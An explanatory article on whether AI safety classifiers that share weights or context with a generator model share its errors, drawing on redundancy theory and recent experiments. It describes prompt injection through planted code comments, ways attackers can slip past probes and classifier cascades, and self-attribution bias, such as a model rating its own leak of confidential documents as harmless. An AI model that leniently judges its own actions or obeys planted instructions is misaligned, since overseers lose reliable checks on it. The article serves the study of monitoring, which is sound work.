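# Do safety classifiers that share weights with the generator inherit its contextual biases?

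## What a generator and its safety classifier can share

A safety classifier judges whether a prompt, answer or action in an AI system is safe. In systems built on large language models, it works alongside a generator, the model that writes the answers or takes the actions. Developers can build the classifier as a separate program, or partly or wholly from the generator. Reusing the generator saves computing time, but text that misleads the generator may then also mislead the classifier, causing it to pass output it was meant to stop.

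Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to free up space on a server. For an hour the agent lists directories, reads log files and other programmers' notes in the code, and deletes old build files with the programmer's approval. Then it proposes a command that would delete a directory of customers' uploads. A safety classifier must allow or block the command. The command is the content under judgement, and everything in the preceding hour is its context. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) built test cases much like this one in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They planted comments in source files, disguised as maintainers' notes and worded to induce insecure code, and then asked models to rate the risk of the resulting code.

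### The parts of a language model

A language model consists of layers, each holding large tables of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. When the model processes a text, each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations. Activations depend on the text, so a generator and its classifier can use the same weights but share no activations if they process different texts.

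Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the amount of text a model can refer to while it produces the next token; Anthropic's *Glossary* likens it to a working memory. The coding agent's context window holds the request, the logs, the notes and the agent's earlier messages. To avoid processing all this again at each step, the system stores some of the activations for every past token in a key-value cache.

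Pretraining produces a base model by training a network to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains the base model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it an assistant or a classifier. *Collaborative and Efficient Fine-tuning* (2026) writes this as an update of a pretrained weight matrix W₀ to W₀ + ΔW. In this notation, a generator and its classifier have a common origin if the generator runs on W₀ + ΔW₁ and the classifier runs on a separate full set of weights, W₀ + ΔW₂. They have shared weights if the classifier uses the generator's W₀ + ΔW₁ and adds a small part of its own.

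### Six arrangements

The table sets out six ways of connecting a classifier to the coding agent, roughly from the most shared to the least.

| Arrangement | Context | Activations | Weights | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review in the same conversation | All of it, with the command standing as the model's own | Yes, through the cache | All | Same model |
| Self-review in a fresh conversation | Whatever the developer copies across | No | All | Same model |
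| Activation probe | All of it up to the point of reading, through the activations | Yes | All except the probe's own few | Same model |
| Shared-backbone classifier | All of it up to the point of reading, through the reused layers | Yes, in the reused layers | Most; the last layers or an adapter are its own | Same model |
| Guard model from the same base | Whatever the developer passes on as text | No | Separate copy | Same base model |
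| Guard model from another family | Whatever the developer passes on as text | No | Separate | Different base model |

Self-review in the same conversation needs no extra model. After the agent proposes the command, the system asks it how risky the command is. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of this among its baselines, which appends a judging instruction after the model's reply, as a separate turn, and reuses the cache. Khullar and colleagues distinguish a same-turn format, where the model writes the action and the rating in a single response, from a previous-turn format, where the rating comes in a later turn. They say developers might find the follow-up question tempting partly because of the savings from a shared cache.

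In a fresh conversation, the same model receives the command in a user's message, and nothing in the format shows that the model wrote it. The weights are identical, but no activations carry over. The developer chooses whether to include the command alone, the command with the original request, or the whole transcript.

An activation probe is much smaller, often a single linear formula applied to the generator's activations. The probe in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, multiplies the activations h at one layer by learned weights w, adds a constant and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. A conversation has many tokens, so the probe needs a rule for combining them. Averaging over all tokens can hide one dangerous line among many harmless ones. The paper's alternative is to score each token separately, keep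 a running average that gives the newest token half the weight, and take the highest value it reaches. Under any rule, the activations at the command already reflect the text before it, so the developer cannot withhold the conversation from the probe as they could from a separate classifier.

Some probes use many layers. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a linear probe on each layer, keep the units with the largest probe weights, and feed those units from all layers into a small network. Their method can be applied to any standard transformer, but it is an activation probe as the table defines the term only if that model is the generator. If it is applied to a second model that reads the transcript, it shares no more with the generator than a guard model does.

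Unlike a probe, a shared-backbone classifier has its own layers or adapters, which transform the generator's activations before classification. An early related design is *DIRECTOR* (2022), a dialogue model with one output head for the next word and another for classification, trained with equal weight on generation and classification examples. Later designs usually leave the generator unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues retrain only the final layer or layers for classification, on a branch that splits from the main model just before them. *LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024) puts small adapters on a second path, so the classifier doesn't affect text generation.

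*Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) describes the most closely integrated version. The generator has 28 layers. The lower half runs once for both generation and classification, and then the path splits. On the classifier's side, the feed-forward part of each upper layer computes y = Wx + sB(Ax), where W is the generator's weight matrix, A and B are two thin matrices that make up the adapter, and s is a scaling factor. A small head at the end gives a safety score at every new token, and the system can stop the generator as soon as the score crosses a limit. For all earlier tokens, the classifier uses the generator's key-value cache instead of processing the conversation itself. The generator does not use the classifier's activations.

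A guard model is itself a language model. According to *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), the widely used open ones have 2 to 27 billion weights, and their developers fine-tuned them on about 10,000 to 87,000 examples to generate a verdict. For *Llama Guard* (2023), Inan, Upasani and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2. Their guard model's input contains a list of forbidden categories, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation, and the required output format. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first token serves as the score.

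Whether a guard model shares an origin with the generator depends on the pairing. Llama Guard has the same base as a Llama 2 assistant but comes from a different family than a Mistral assistant. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) selected its comparison guards partly by model family. It included a Mistral-based guard because one of its own detectors used that family, and a Gemma-based guard to represent a different one. All the comparison guards classified raw text, without access to activations.

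Two cases fall between the rows. In the first, a developer fine-tunes a smaller sibling of the generator, as Cunningham and colleagues did for their baselines. This guard belongs to the same family but never had the generator's weights, so any shared tendencies would have to come from similar training. In the second, a developer adds a low-rank adapter to every layer of the generator. The generator's large weight matrices stay the same, but this is in practice a guard model from the same base because, as Krishna and colleagues point out, the adapter changes all the intermediate activations, and the whole model has to run a second time.

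The rows are only roughly ordered, because context and weights can vary independently. A probe has far fewer parameters of its own than a fresh copy of the generator, but the probe works from the full conversation, while the fresh copy may receive only one line. A guard model from another family shares no weights with the agent, but it still receives every misleading sentence if the developer gives it the whole transcript.

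### Needed context and contextual bias

Withholding the conversation from the classifier is not a general fix, because whether a reply is harmful often depends on the conversation. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021) calls this context-sensitive unsafety and gives the example of "I think so", which is harmless alone but unsafe as an answer to a racist claim. A judging prompt in *Jagged Judges* (2026) tells the model to consider the full conversation, since a reply that looks benign in isolation can be harmful after the requests that led up to it. The safety of an action can also depend on context. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) builds scenarios in which a new fact about the world reverses which action is safe, and it gives some classifiers only the proposed action and others the full state of the world. If the programmer had said that the uploads directory held only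 test copies, a classifier that blocked its deletion because it hadn't seen that statement would be making a mistake.

Contextual bias is a change in an output or verdict caused by surrounding text that does not alter how harmful the content is. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) formalizes the corresponding requirement for systems that add retrieved documents to the user's query. Let g(x, y) be the classifier's verdict on the response y in the context x, and let x′ be the same context with added documents that leave the safety of the query and response unchanged. A robust classifier satisfies g(x, y) = g(x′, y). If the added text turns a correct verdict into a wrong one, the change is a negative flip, and the reverse is a positive flip. Positive flips improve test scores, but the verdict still depended on text that should not have affected it.

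For the coding agent, an hour of friendly, successful routine work is context of this kind, because it doesn't affect what the command would delete. It is less clear whether a note in the code claiming that nightly backups cover the uploads counts. If the note is true, the deletion does less damage and the classifier should take that into account, but a classifier that sees only the text can't tell whether it is true. Clean experiments on contextual bias therefore need added text that clearly has no bearing on the harm.

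### What "inherit" can mean

A classifier inherits an error from the generator when both err in the same direction on the same input because of something they share. People use "inherit" in at least three senses.

The classifier may be swayed by the same text that sways the generator. For example, a planted note might urge whoever reads it to clear the disk without asking. The agent obeys, and the classifier, which also has the note in its input, rates the deletion as routine. Without the note, neither would make the mistake. This shared error comes from the context and can occur without shared weights, though sharing weights may make the two more likely to react alike.

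The classifier may also share a gap in ability or training with the generator. If the agent writes the deletion in an obscure encoding and neither component recognises what the command does, changing the surrounding conversation will not help. This gap would show up as both components failing on the same items in any context.

The generator and classifier may instead have learned the same bias in pretraining, such as a readiness to trust anything laid out like official documentation. This could explain why two models with a common origin are swayed by the same text or miss the same problems. Supporting this causal claim would require comparing generator-classifier pairs that share a base model with pairs that do not. A joint failure alone is weak evidence, because some commands are hard for almost any classifier to catch.

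Self-review adds another problem, self-attribution bias, which Khullar and colleagues define as a model's tendency to rate an action as more correct or less risky when the prompt implicitly frames it as the model's own. The word "inherit" doesn't fit this bias well, because the generator need not have had it while writing the command. Khullar and colleagues study the bias by separating on-policy evaluation, where a model rates what it has just produced, from off-policy evaluation, where it rates fixed material from elsewhere.

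### Error rates

Most classifiers produce a risk score, and the system blocks anything that scores above a preset threshold. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes this design for several common types of classifier. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful cases that the classifier lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it blocks. If 50 of 1,000 proposed commands are harmful, and the classifier blocks 40 of the harmful ones and 19 of the harmless ones, its false-negative rate is 10 in 50, or 20%, and its false-positive rate is 19 in 950, or 2%. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate or leaves it unchanged, but the classifier then misses more harmful cases.

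AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a classifier's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of harmful cases caught against the share of harmless cases blocked at each threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (ties count half), so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. Because a classifier that interrupts ordinary users too often is of little use, Cunningham and colleagues compute a variant that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

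AUROC can miss contextual bias altogether because it depends only on how the scores are ranked. Suppose a classifier with a threshold of 0.6 scores two harmful commands at 0.9 and 0.7 and two harmless ones at 0.4 and 0.3. If a long, friendly conversation lowers all four scores by 0.2, the ranking doesn't change and the AUROC is still 1. But the second harmful command now scores 0.5 and gets through, so the false-negative rate rises from zero to 50%. Even the false-negative rate averages over all harmful cases, including many that the generator would never have produced. For a classifier meant to catch a generator's failures, a more useful measure is the conditional miss rate, which is the share of those failures that the classifier also misses.

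## The theory of joint failure, and the case for each design

Harmful output reaches a user only if the generator produces it and the classifier lets it through. How often both happen depends on the failure rate of each component and on how correlated their failures are. Much of the theory comes from software engineering, where researchers in the 1980s studied whether separately written programs could compensate for each other's faults.

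### Failure rates and error correlation

Let p be the share of harmful requests with which the generator complies, and let q be the share of the same requests for which the classifier would pass a harmful answer. If the two failed independently, both would fail on a share pq of the requests. To allow for dependence, give each component a variable that equals 1 when it fails and 0 when it doesn't. The generator's variable has mean p and variance p(1 − p), and the classifier's has mean q and variance q(1 − q). Their covariance is the joint failure rate minus pq. The error correlation r is this covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so

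P(both fail) = pq + r·√(p(1 − p)·q(1 − q)).

Dividing by p gives the conditional miss rate:

P(classifier misses, given that the generator failed) = q + r·√(q(1 − q)(1 − p)/p).

Suppose a generator complies with 10% of harmful requests. Its developer can build a classifier into it that misses 5% of harmful cases, or run a smaller separate model that misses 20% but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with the generator's. The table uses these invented figures to compare the two at several values of r.

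| Classifier | Misses overall | r | Both fail | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the generator | 5% | 0 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Inside the generator | 5% | 0.2 | 1.8% | 18% |
| Inside the generator | 5% | 0.41 | 3.2% | 32% |
| Inside the generator | 5% | 0.5 | 3.8% | 38% |
| Separate | 20% | 0 | 2.0% | 20% |
| Separate | 20% | 0.1 | 3.2% | 32% |

The inside classifier is the better choice only if the correlation is below about 0.41. A developer who tested each classifier alone would find one four times as accurate as the other, but could not tell from this which system lets less harm through.

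The correlation coefficient r can't reach 1 unless the two failure rates are equal. The inside classifier misses only 5% of cases, so the two components can't both fail on more than 5%, which caps r at about 0.69. The same r also means different things for different generators. If further safety training cuts the generator's failures from 10% to 1% and r stays at 0.2, the inside classifier's conditional miss rate rises from 18% to 48%. The joint failure rate still falls, from 1.8% to about 0.5%, but the classifier now catches only about half of the generator's failures. An r measured on one pair of models is therefore a poor guide to another pair, and the conditional miss rate is safer to report.

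### Inputs of unequal difficulty

The formula takes r as given. An explanation of why r is usually above zero came from two researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They imagined the whole population of programs that programmers might write to one specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of those programs that fail on x, so θ measures how difficult the input is. Pick two programs at random, with no contact between their authors, and the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, the joint failure rate is

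E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The squared mean is the probability that two programs would fail together if their failures were independent, and the variance of difficulty is the amount added to it. Because a variance is never negative, programs drawn this way fail together, on average, at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the two probabilities are equal only if every input that occurs in practice is equally difficult.

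For a generator and a classifier, θ(x) is the chance that a component errs on input x, where x is the whole conversation, including the request. Suppose that in 90% of conversations each component fails 2% of the time. The other 10% contain misleading text, such as the planted maintainers' notes in the coding example, and there each component fails 82% of the time. Each then fails on 10% of conversations overall. Both fail on 0.04% of the ordinary conversations and 67% of the misleading ones, or 6.8% of all conversations. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1%. The conditional miss rate is 68%, and r is 0.64.

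Nothing passes between the two components in this example. The generator fails in ten of every hundred conversations on average, and about eight of those failures occur in misleading conversations, where the classifier is also likely to fail. A high error correlation therefore doesn't prove that the classifier has inherited anything from the generator's weights.

The gap between the true joint failure rate and the rate predicted by assuming independence can be much wider when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If two such programs failed independently, both would fail on about 0.003% of inputs, but the model gives 0.37%, roughly a hundred times as much. Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that one correlation coefficient could describe joint failure,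 since the chance of a shared error varies from input to input. The coefficient of 0.64 in the earlier example does not show that nearly all the joint failures come from a tenth of the conversations.

The model generously assumes that the two failures are independent once x is fixed. Littlewood and colleagues noted that advocates of separately developed programs might regard even this as an unattainable ideal. The assumption is even more doubtful for a classifier that reads the generator's activations, because any error in the reused layers on a particular run affects both the classifier and the generator. Any dependence this causes would add to what the variance term already captures.

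### Components with different weaknesses

A generator and a classifier do different jobs, so they need not find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and for methods A and B the joint failure rate becomes

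E[θ_A·θ_B] = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, both fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose the failure rates are the same as in the earlier example, but the classifier's difficult 10% of conversations doesn't overlap with the generator's. Each component still fails on 10% of conversations overall, but both fail on only 0.36%. If half of the difficult conversations overlap, both fail on about 3.6%. When the generator fails, the classifier therefore misses 3.6% of the failures with no overlap, 36% with half overlap, and 68% with full overlap, though its overall miss rate is the same in all three cases.

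Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, but thought it reasonable to expect some difference between methods. Any difference makes a mixed pair better than at least one of the two single-method pairs. They also warned against choosing a second method only because it differs from the first. If method B produces much less reliable programs than method A, a mixed pair can fail together more often than two programs built by A. However, a pair built by two individually weaker but very different methods can fail together less often than the best single-method pair. The table's comparison of an accurate inside classifier with a weaker separate one involves the same trade-off between reliability and difference.

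The covariance can also be split in a way that bears on contextual bias. Treat each input as a piece of content, such as a command, placed in some context. For each piece of content, average a component's failure rate over all the contexts, and call the averages m_A and m_B. By a standard identity,

Cov(θ_A, θ_B) = Cov(m_A, m_B) + E[Cov(θ_A, θ_B | content)].

The term Cov(m_A, m_B) captures shared gaps in ability, such as the obscure encoding that neither component can read. The remaining term is large when the same surrounding text sways both components on the same command, and only this term can reflect inherited contextual bias. A survey that reports overall error correlation combines the two terms. An experiment that holds the command fixed and changes the conversation can measure the contextual term separately, but it can't show whether the shared text or shared weights caused it.

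### Separately written programs in practice

In the 1980s, independence between separately written programs mattered in practice. The Airbus A310 ran two programs on different microprocessors to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much for too long. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a test of whether such programs fail independently.

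Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students agreed not to discuss the work with each other. Each received fifteen sample inputs with the correct outputs, and each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared every result with the output of a program that an earlier project had tested extensively.

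Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs, eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson computed a z-statistic of 100.51 and would have rejected independence at anything above 2.33. Their statistic implies that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs.

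Their table of coincident failures between the universities also shows that an average failure rate can be a poor guide to how a particular pair will fail together. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times. Version 20, from Irvine, failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall, but it failed on all 323 of those inputs. If version 20 had been the safety check on version 8, its conditional miss rate would have been 100%.

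About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong at limited numerical precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' grasp of numerical analysis and geometry, and found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain these faults. They offered two possible reasons why the programs shared so many faults. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or ordinary testing may remove the faults unique to one program and leave the shared ones. The second possibility also applies to language models. If developers tune a generator and a guard model against the same public collections of harmful prompts, both may still fail on whatever those collections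 leave out.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested one application, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and they did not conclude that redundancy is useless. Littlewood and colleagues reported that when the experimenters combined the programs in groups of three and took the majority answer, the groups failed on average about a tenth as often as single programs, although some groups did considerably worse than some single programs.

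Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used the original specification, 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200-case test. On a million inputs, two or more of these 48 failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. They traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Majority voting among groups of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

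The agents ran on models from several companies, so separate weights and even separate developers did not make their errors independent. The models may still have learned from much the same text, and Ron and colleagues list shared training data among the things their design couldn't control for. But in both experiments every program performed the same task, whereas a safety classifier judges the text that a generator writes. This difference in task is a form of diversity of method in Littlewood and Miller's sense. The experiments are strong evidence against assuming independent errors, but we can't use them to find the value of r for a generator and its classifier.

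### The case for a separate classifier

One argument for a separate guard model is that its errors will differ from the generator's. Models with separate weights won't necessarily have identical faults, and in both programming experiments separately made versions gave large average gains, though well short of what independent errors would give. A developer who multiplies the two models' miss rates together is assuming that their errors are independent, but how much different language models share errors is an empirical question, which later surveys have measured.

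Testing can't easily justify assuming independence when the target failure rate is very low. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could do so at the reliability that life-critical software needs. To show with 95% confidence that a generator and classifier fail together on fewer than one in a million harmful requests, a developer would need to test about three million representative ones without a joint failure.

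A stronger argument for a separate guard model is that an attacker then needs text that works on two sets of weights. A probe reads the activations of the model the attacker is trying to manipulate, so a phrase that makes the generator treat a dangerous request as a chemistry exercise may also shift the probe's score. Cunningham and colleagues gave this as one reason their probes might do relatively worse under direct attack than in their tests, where the attackers had targeted other models and knew nothing of the probes.

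It is difficult to express how much that adds as an average failure rate, because an attacker chooses the inputs. In the example of the misleading conversations, both components fail on 6.8% of conversations overall. An attacker who has learned what misleads them will use only misleading conversations, which raises the joint failure rate to 67%. Full independence doesn't remove the problem either. If both components fail together on 1% of attempts, and separate attempts succeed or fail independently, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance that at least one gets through, and can then use it again. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, observed that once computer intruders find a hole, they may exploit it intensively until someone closes it. They still thought a probabilistic treatment valid for security, since the defender remains uncertain about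 what attackers will do. The useful quantity is then the effort needed to find an input that defeats both components, which a fixed set of test prompts doesn't measure.

Separating the two components also hinders an attacker only if they respond differently to the same text. If a guard model reads the whole conversation and is as susceptible to official-looking text as the generator, one planted note may defeat both.

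The remaining argument for a separate guard model is that it is easier to maintain. Because the guard reads ordinary text, a developer can retrain it against a new attack without changing the generator, or replace the generator and keep the guard. Training the generator itself to classify would remove this freedom. Cunningham and colleagues listed the drawbacks as possible side effects on the generator's main work, less flexibility in patching it, and more complexity in an already complex training process.

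A shared-backbone classifier avoids most of this, since developers can retrain its branch without changing the generator. However, a probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one generator, so when the developer changes the generator, the probe needs to be retested and probably retrained. Faster updates shorten the time a shared weakness remains unfixed, but they do not lower the error correlation at any given moment.

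### The case for sharing the generator's computation

The main argument for sharing weights is that a generator must somehow represent what it writes. When a model answers in a cipher it learned during the conversation, its activations have to carry the content of the answer, even though the output looks like gibberish. A probe may be able to read that content directly, while a smaller guard model has to decode it from the text and may not be able to.

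*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) adds a theoretical argument in the same direction. It shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filters that examine only a model's prompts and outputs face large computational barriers to preventing harmful content. It concludes that developers can't make an intelligent system safe by attaching a separate, external judge. This result limits what external filters can guarantee, but it doesn't give an error rate for any particular guard model on real requests or show that a probe would succeed.

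A model can also represent the content of an answer without representing that it is harmful. To write the deletion command in the coding example, the agent needs the right path and syntax, but it doesn't need to represent that the directory holds customers' only copies. If a planted note has led the agent to treat the directory as a temporary cache, the activations the probe reads may well contain the same mistake the probe was supposed to catch.

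How closely a probe's errors follow the generator's therefore depends on where the generator goes wrong. Some attacks may change only the generator's readiness to comply, while it still represents the request as dangerous. A probe could then catch nearly all of the resulting failures, and its errors would be almost uncorrelated with the generator's even though the two share all their weights. Other attacks may change how the generator represents the request, and then both would tend to fail. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* favours the first possibility, claiming that an attacker can trick a model's final output but will find it much harder to manipulate its internal representations. Cunningham and colleagues were less sure, warning that probes sit inside the model under attack. Neither view follows from the architecture alone, but direct tests of probes give evidence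 on which is nearer the truth.

Supporters of sharing also argue that a weaker checker may fail to understand a stronger generator. The checker may lack the ability, as with the cipher, or it may lack context. Anthropic describes attacks in which the user has the model refer to dangerous reagents as "food flavorings". To a classifier that reads only the answer, this looks like harmless cooking. Anthropic let the classifier read the user's messages along with the answer, which cut successful attacks by human testers by more than half. This didn't require sharing weights with the generator, though the larger input took 50% more computation. A developer should therefore check whether a guard model has enough context before concluding that it is too weak. But extra context also exposes the guard to more of the text that swayed the generator.

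The argument from cost is the least disputed. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model from the same company, adds about 25% to the cost of running the system, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A probe adds almost nothing. The saving can also improve safety, because a developer who can't afford to run a large guard model on every conversation may leave some unchecked or use a small guard with a higher miss rate. At equal cost, the comparison is often between a probe on a strong model and a weak separate model, as in the table at the start.

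### Layers of defence

Developers can combine designs so that one safeguard can hold where another fails. This is known as defence in depth, and its value also depends on how often the safeguards fail together. Dung and Mai (2025) give the two extremes in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in ten billion cases if they were independent, and 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated. The misleading conversations fall between these extremes. Ten components with that pattern of difficulty would all fail on about 1.4% of conversations, and going from two components to three would reduce joint failure only from 6.8% to 5.5%.

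Dung and Mai examined seven AI safety methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three methods that developers can adopt easily shared almost all of their weaknesses: training on human ratings, training on another model's ratings, and training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. All three might fail, for example, if a model learns early to behave well only during training, or if judging an answer is not much easier than producing it. The second condition also matters for safety classifiers, because a small guard model can check a large generator only where checking is easier than generating. Dung and Mai add that, to their knowledge, nobody has shown that training on another model's ratings works when the rating model is substantially weaker than the generator.

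Debate and representation engineering had more complementary weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. This could expose a model that is feigning good behaviour, but it fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty and then alters them. Dung and Mai judge it immune to collusion but vulnerable to a model that feigns good behaviour from early on. Together the two methods cover almost every condition on the list.

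Dung and Mai call their analysis tentative. It relies on arguments about each method, not measured failure rates, and deliberately leaves out monitoring, which includes safety classifiers. But its principle for choosing methods can be applied to classifiers too. A method that fails more often can be worth more than a better one if it fails in different conditions. In the most ambitious version of this approach, which Littlewood and Strigini called tailored diversity, the designer learns which threats are most likely to get past one layer and makes the next layer especially strong against them. For a generator and its classifier, that would mean training the classifier on the generator's actual failures, including the conversations that led to them, instead of a general collection of harmful text.

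Anthropic reports that a probe and a separate guard model each caught things the other missed in its tests, which is a reason to combine them. Whether correlated errors help or hurt depends on how the two are connected. If either one can block an answer, harm gets through only when both miss it, so a low correlation between their errors helps. To save money, developers often use a cascade instead, in which the probe screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to the guard model. Harm then gets through when either one misses it, so correlated misses are an advantage. If each has a miss rate of 5%, the cascade misses 9.75% of harmful cases when their errors are independent and 5% when their errors coincide completely.

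A developer can offset this by setting the probe's threshold low, so that it misses few harmful requests, and using the guard model to clear the many harmless ones it flags. Uncorrelated errors do help reduce these false positives. Cunningham and colleagues found that a two-stage system sometimes did slightly better than its stronger stage alone, which they attributed to the first stage screening out harmless requests that the stronger stage would have blocked. They added that the improvement might not hold against an attacker, who only needs a reliable way to keep the first stage from flagging a request, because the request then never reaches the stronger stage.

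## Experiments that keep the content fixed and change the context

Tests that put the same content in different contexts have found contextual bias both in models that judge their own work and in guard models that run separately from the generator.

### One action in three formats

In the most direct test of self-review, Khullar and colleagues varied an action's position in the conversation independently of its source. They compared the same-turn and previous-turn formats with a fresh format, in which the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. The action was either the model's own work or fixed material from elsewhere.

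Khullar and colleagues say they studied ten models but list eleven, all from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. The models range from small ones such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-5 Nano to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

The coding tasks started from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports with tests that check whether a fix works. In the first task, each model wrote a patch (a proposed change to the code) and rated its correctness on a ten-point scale, while the tests determined whether it worked. Khullar and colleagues chose bugs that a weaker model, Llama 70B, had failed to fix, so that plausible but wrong patches would be common. In the second task, they planted the disguised maintainers' notes described earlier, which led models to introduce faults such as insecure shell commands and database queries open to injection. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the note, then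 asked the model to rate the patch's security risk or decide whether to approve it.

The computer-use tasks included 200 written scenarios with fixed actions, and half of the scenarios were about phishing or scam emails. In another task, an assistant handled a company's email under threat of replacement and could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

The first coding task gives the clearest measure of accuracy, because the tests provide a right answer to compare the ratings with.

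| Patch under judgement | Format | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own | Fresh conversation | 0.99 |
| Model's own | Previous turn | 0.92 |
| Model's own | Same turn | 0.89 |
| Fixed material | Previous turn | 0.99 |
| Fixed material | Same turn | 0.99 |

In a fresh conversation, the model ranks a randomly chosen pair of working and failing patches in the wrong order about 1% of the time. This rises to 8% in the previous-turn format and 11% in the same-turn format, because the ratings of failing patches rise more than the ratings of working ones.

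The last two rows of the table are less certain because it is unclear which model was the judge. In their text, Khullar and colleagues name Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge for both the own-work and the fixed-material figures. But according to the caption of the figure they cite, GPT-5 wrote all the code and rated it in the on-policy condition, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated it in the off-policy condition. If the caption is right, the comparison between own work and fixed material also changes the judge, so part of the gap could be a difference between the two models. They also write that they present no same-turn results for fixed material, yet they give a figure of 0.99 for that condition. These problems don't affect the first three rows, where one model judged its own patches in all three formats whether the text or the caption is right.

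In the task with planted notes, the format made a model up to five times as likely to approve an insecure patch. The task included only patches where the generator had already failed, so the approval rate is a conditional miss rate. The increase is therefore direct evidence about joint failure, because the note first led the model to write an insecure patch and the format then made the model more likely to approve it.

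In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation but at 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. An earlier conference abstract, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reported a smaller average effect. Models that had been made to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

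The bias did not appear for every model in every task, and it was weakest on question-answering tasks with fixed material. In one of these tasks, models rated the harmfulness of essays. Of the ten models that Khullar and colleagues ranked, only three judged an essay less harmful when it appeared as their own, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shifted the most of the three, by 0.74 points. The other seven became more critical, including Gemma 3, which shifted by 2.42 points. Khullar and colleagues nevertheless describe shifts in the model's own favour as more common.

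Khullar and colleagues varied how many hidden reasoning tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could use before rating the risk of code, and found no consistent change in the bias. Where the bias weakened with longer reasoning, they suggest that the extra text may have made the action look less like something the model had just done.

The datasets and prompts were simple, and the experiments did not cover long agent sessions or sessions in which the system shortens the transcript to save space. They included few cases in which a model chose a severely harmful action on its own. In the computer-use scenarios, the judging models had not generated the actions and may have inferred this. For the same-turn format, the actions came from a model that had not also been asked for a rating, so the measured bias may be smaller than it would be in real use.

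### Shared weights without a shared conversation

In the fresh format, the judge had the same weights as the generator and still ranked the patches almost perfectly. Its judgement became worse only when the patch appeared in the judge's own turn. Shared weights alone were therefore not enough to cause the error.

Khullar and colleagues call this failure relatively easy to avoid, because a developer can copy the transcript and the action into a new conversation and ask for the rating there. The developer loses the savings from a shared cache but doesn't need a second model. One coding product goes further and withholds the agent's own text from its classifier.

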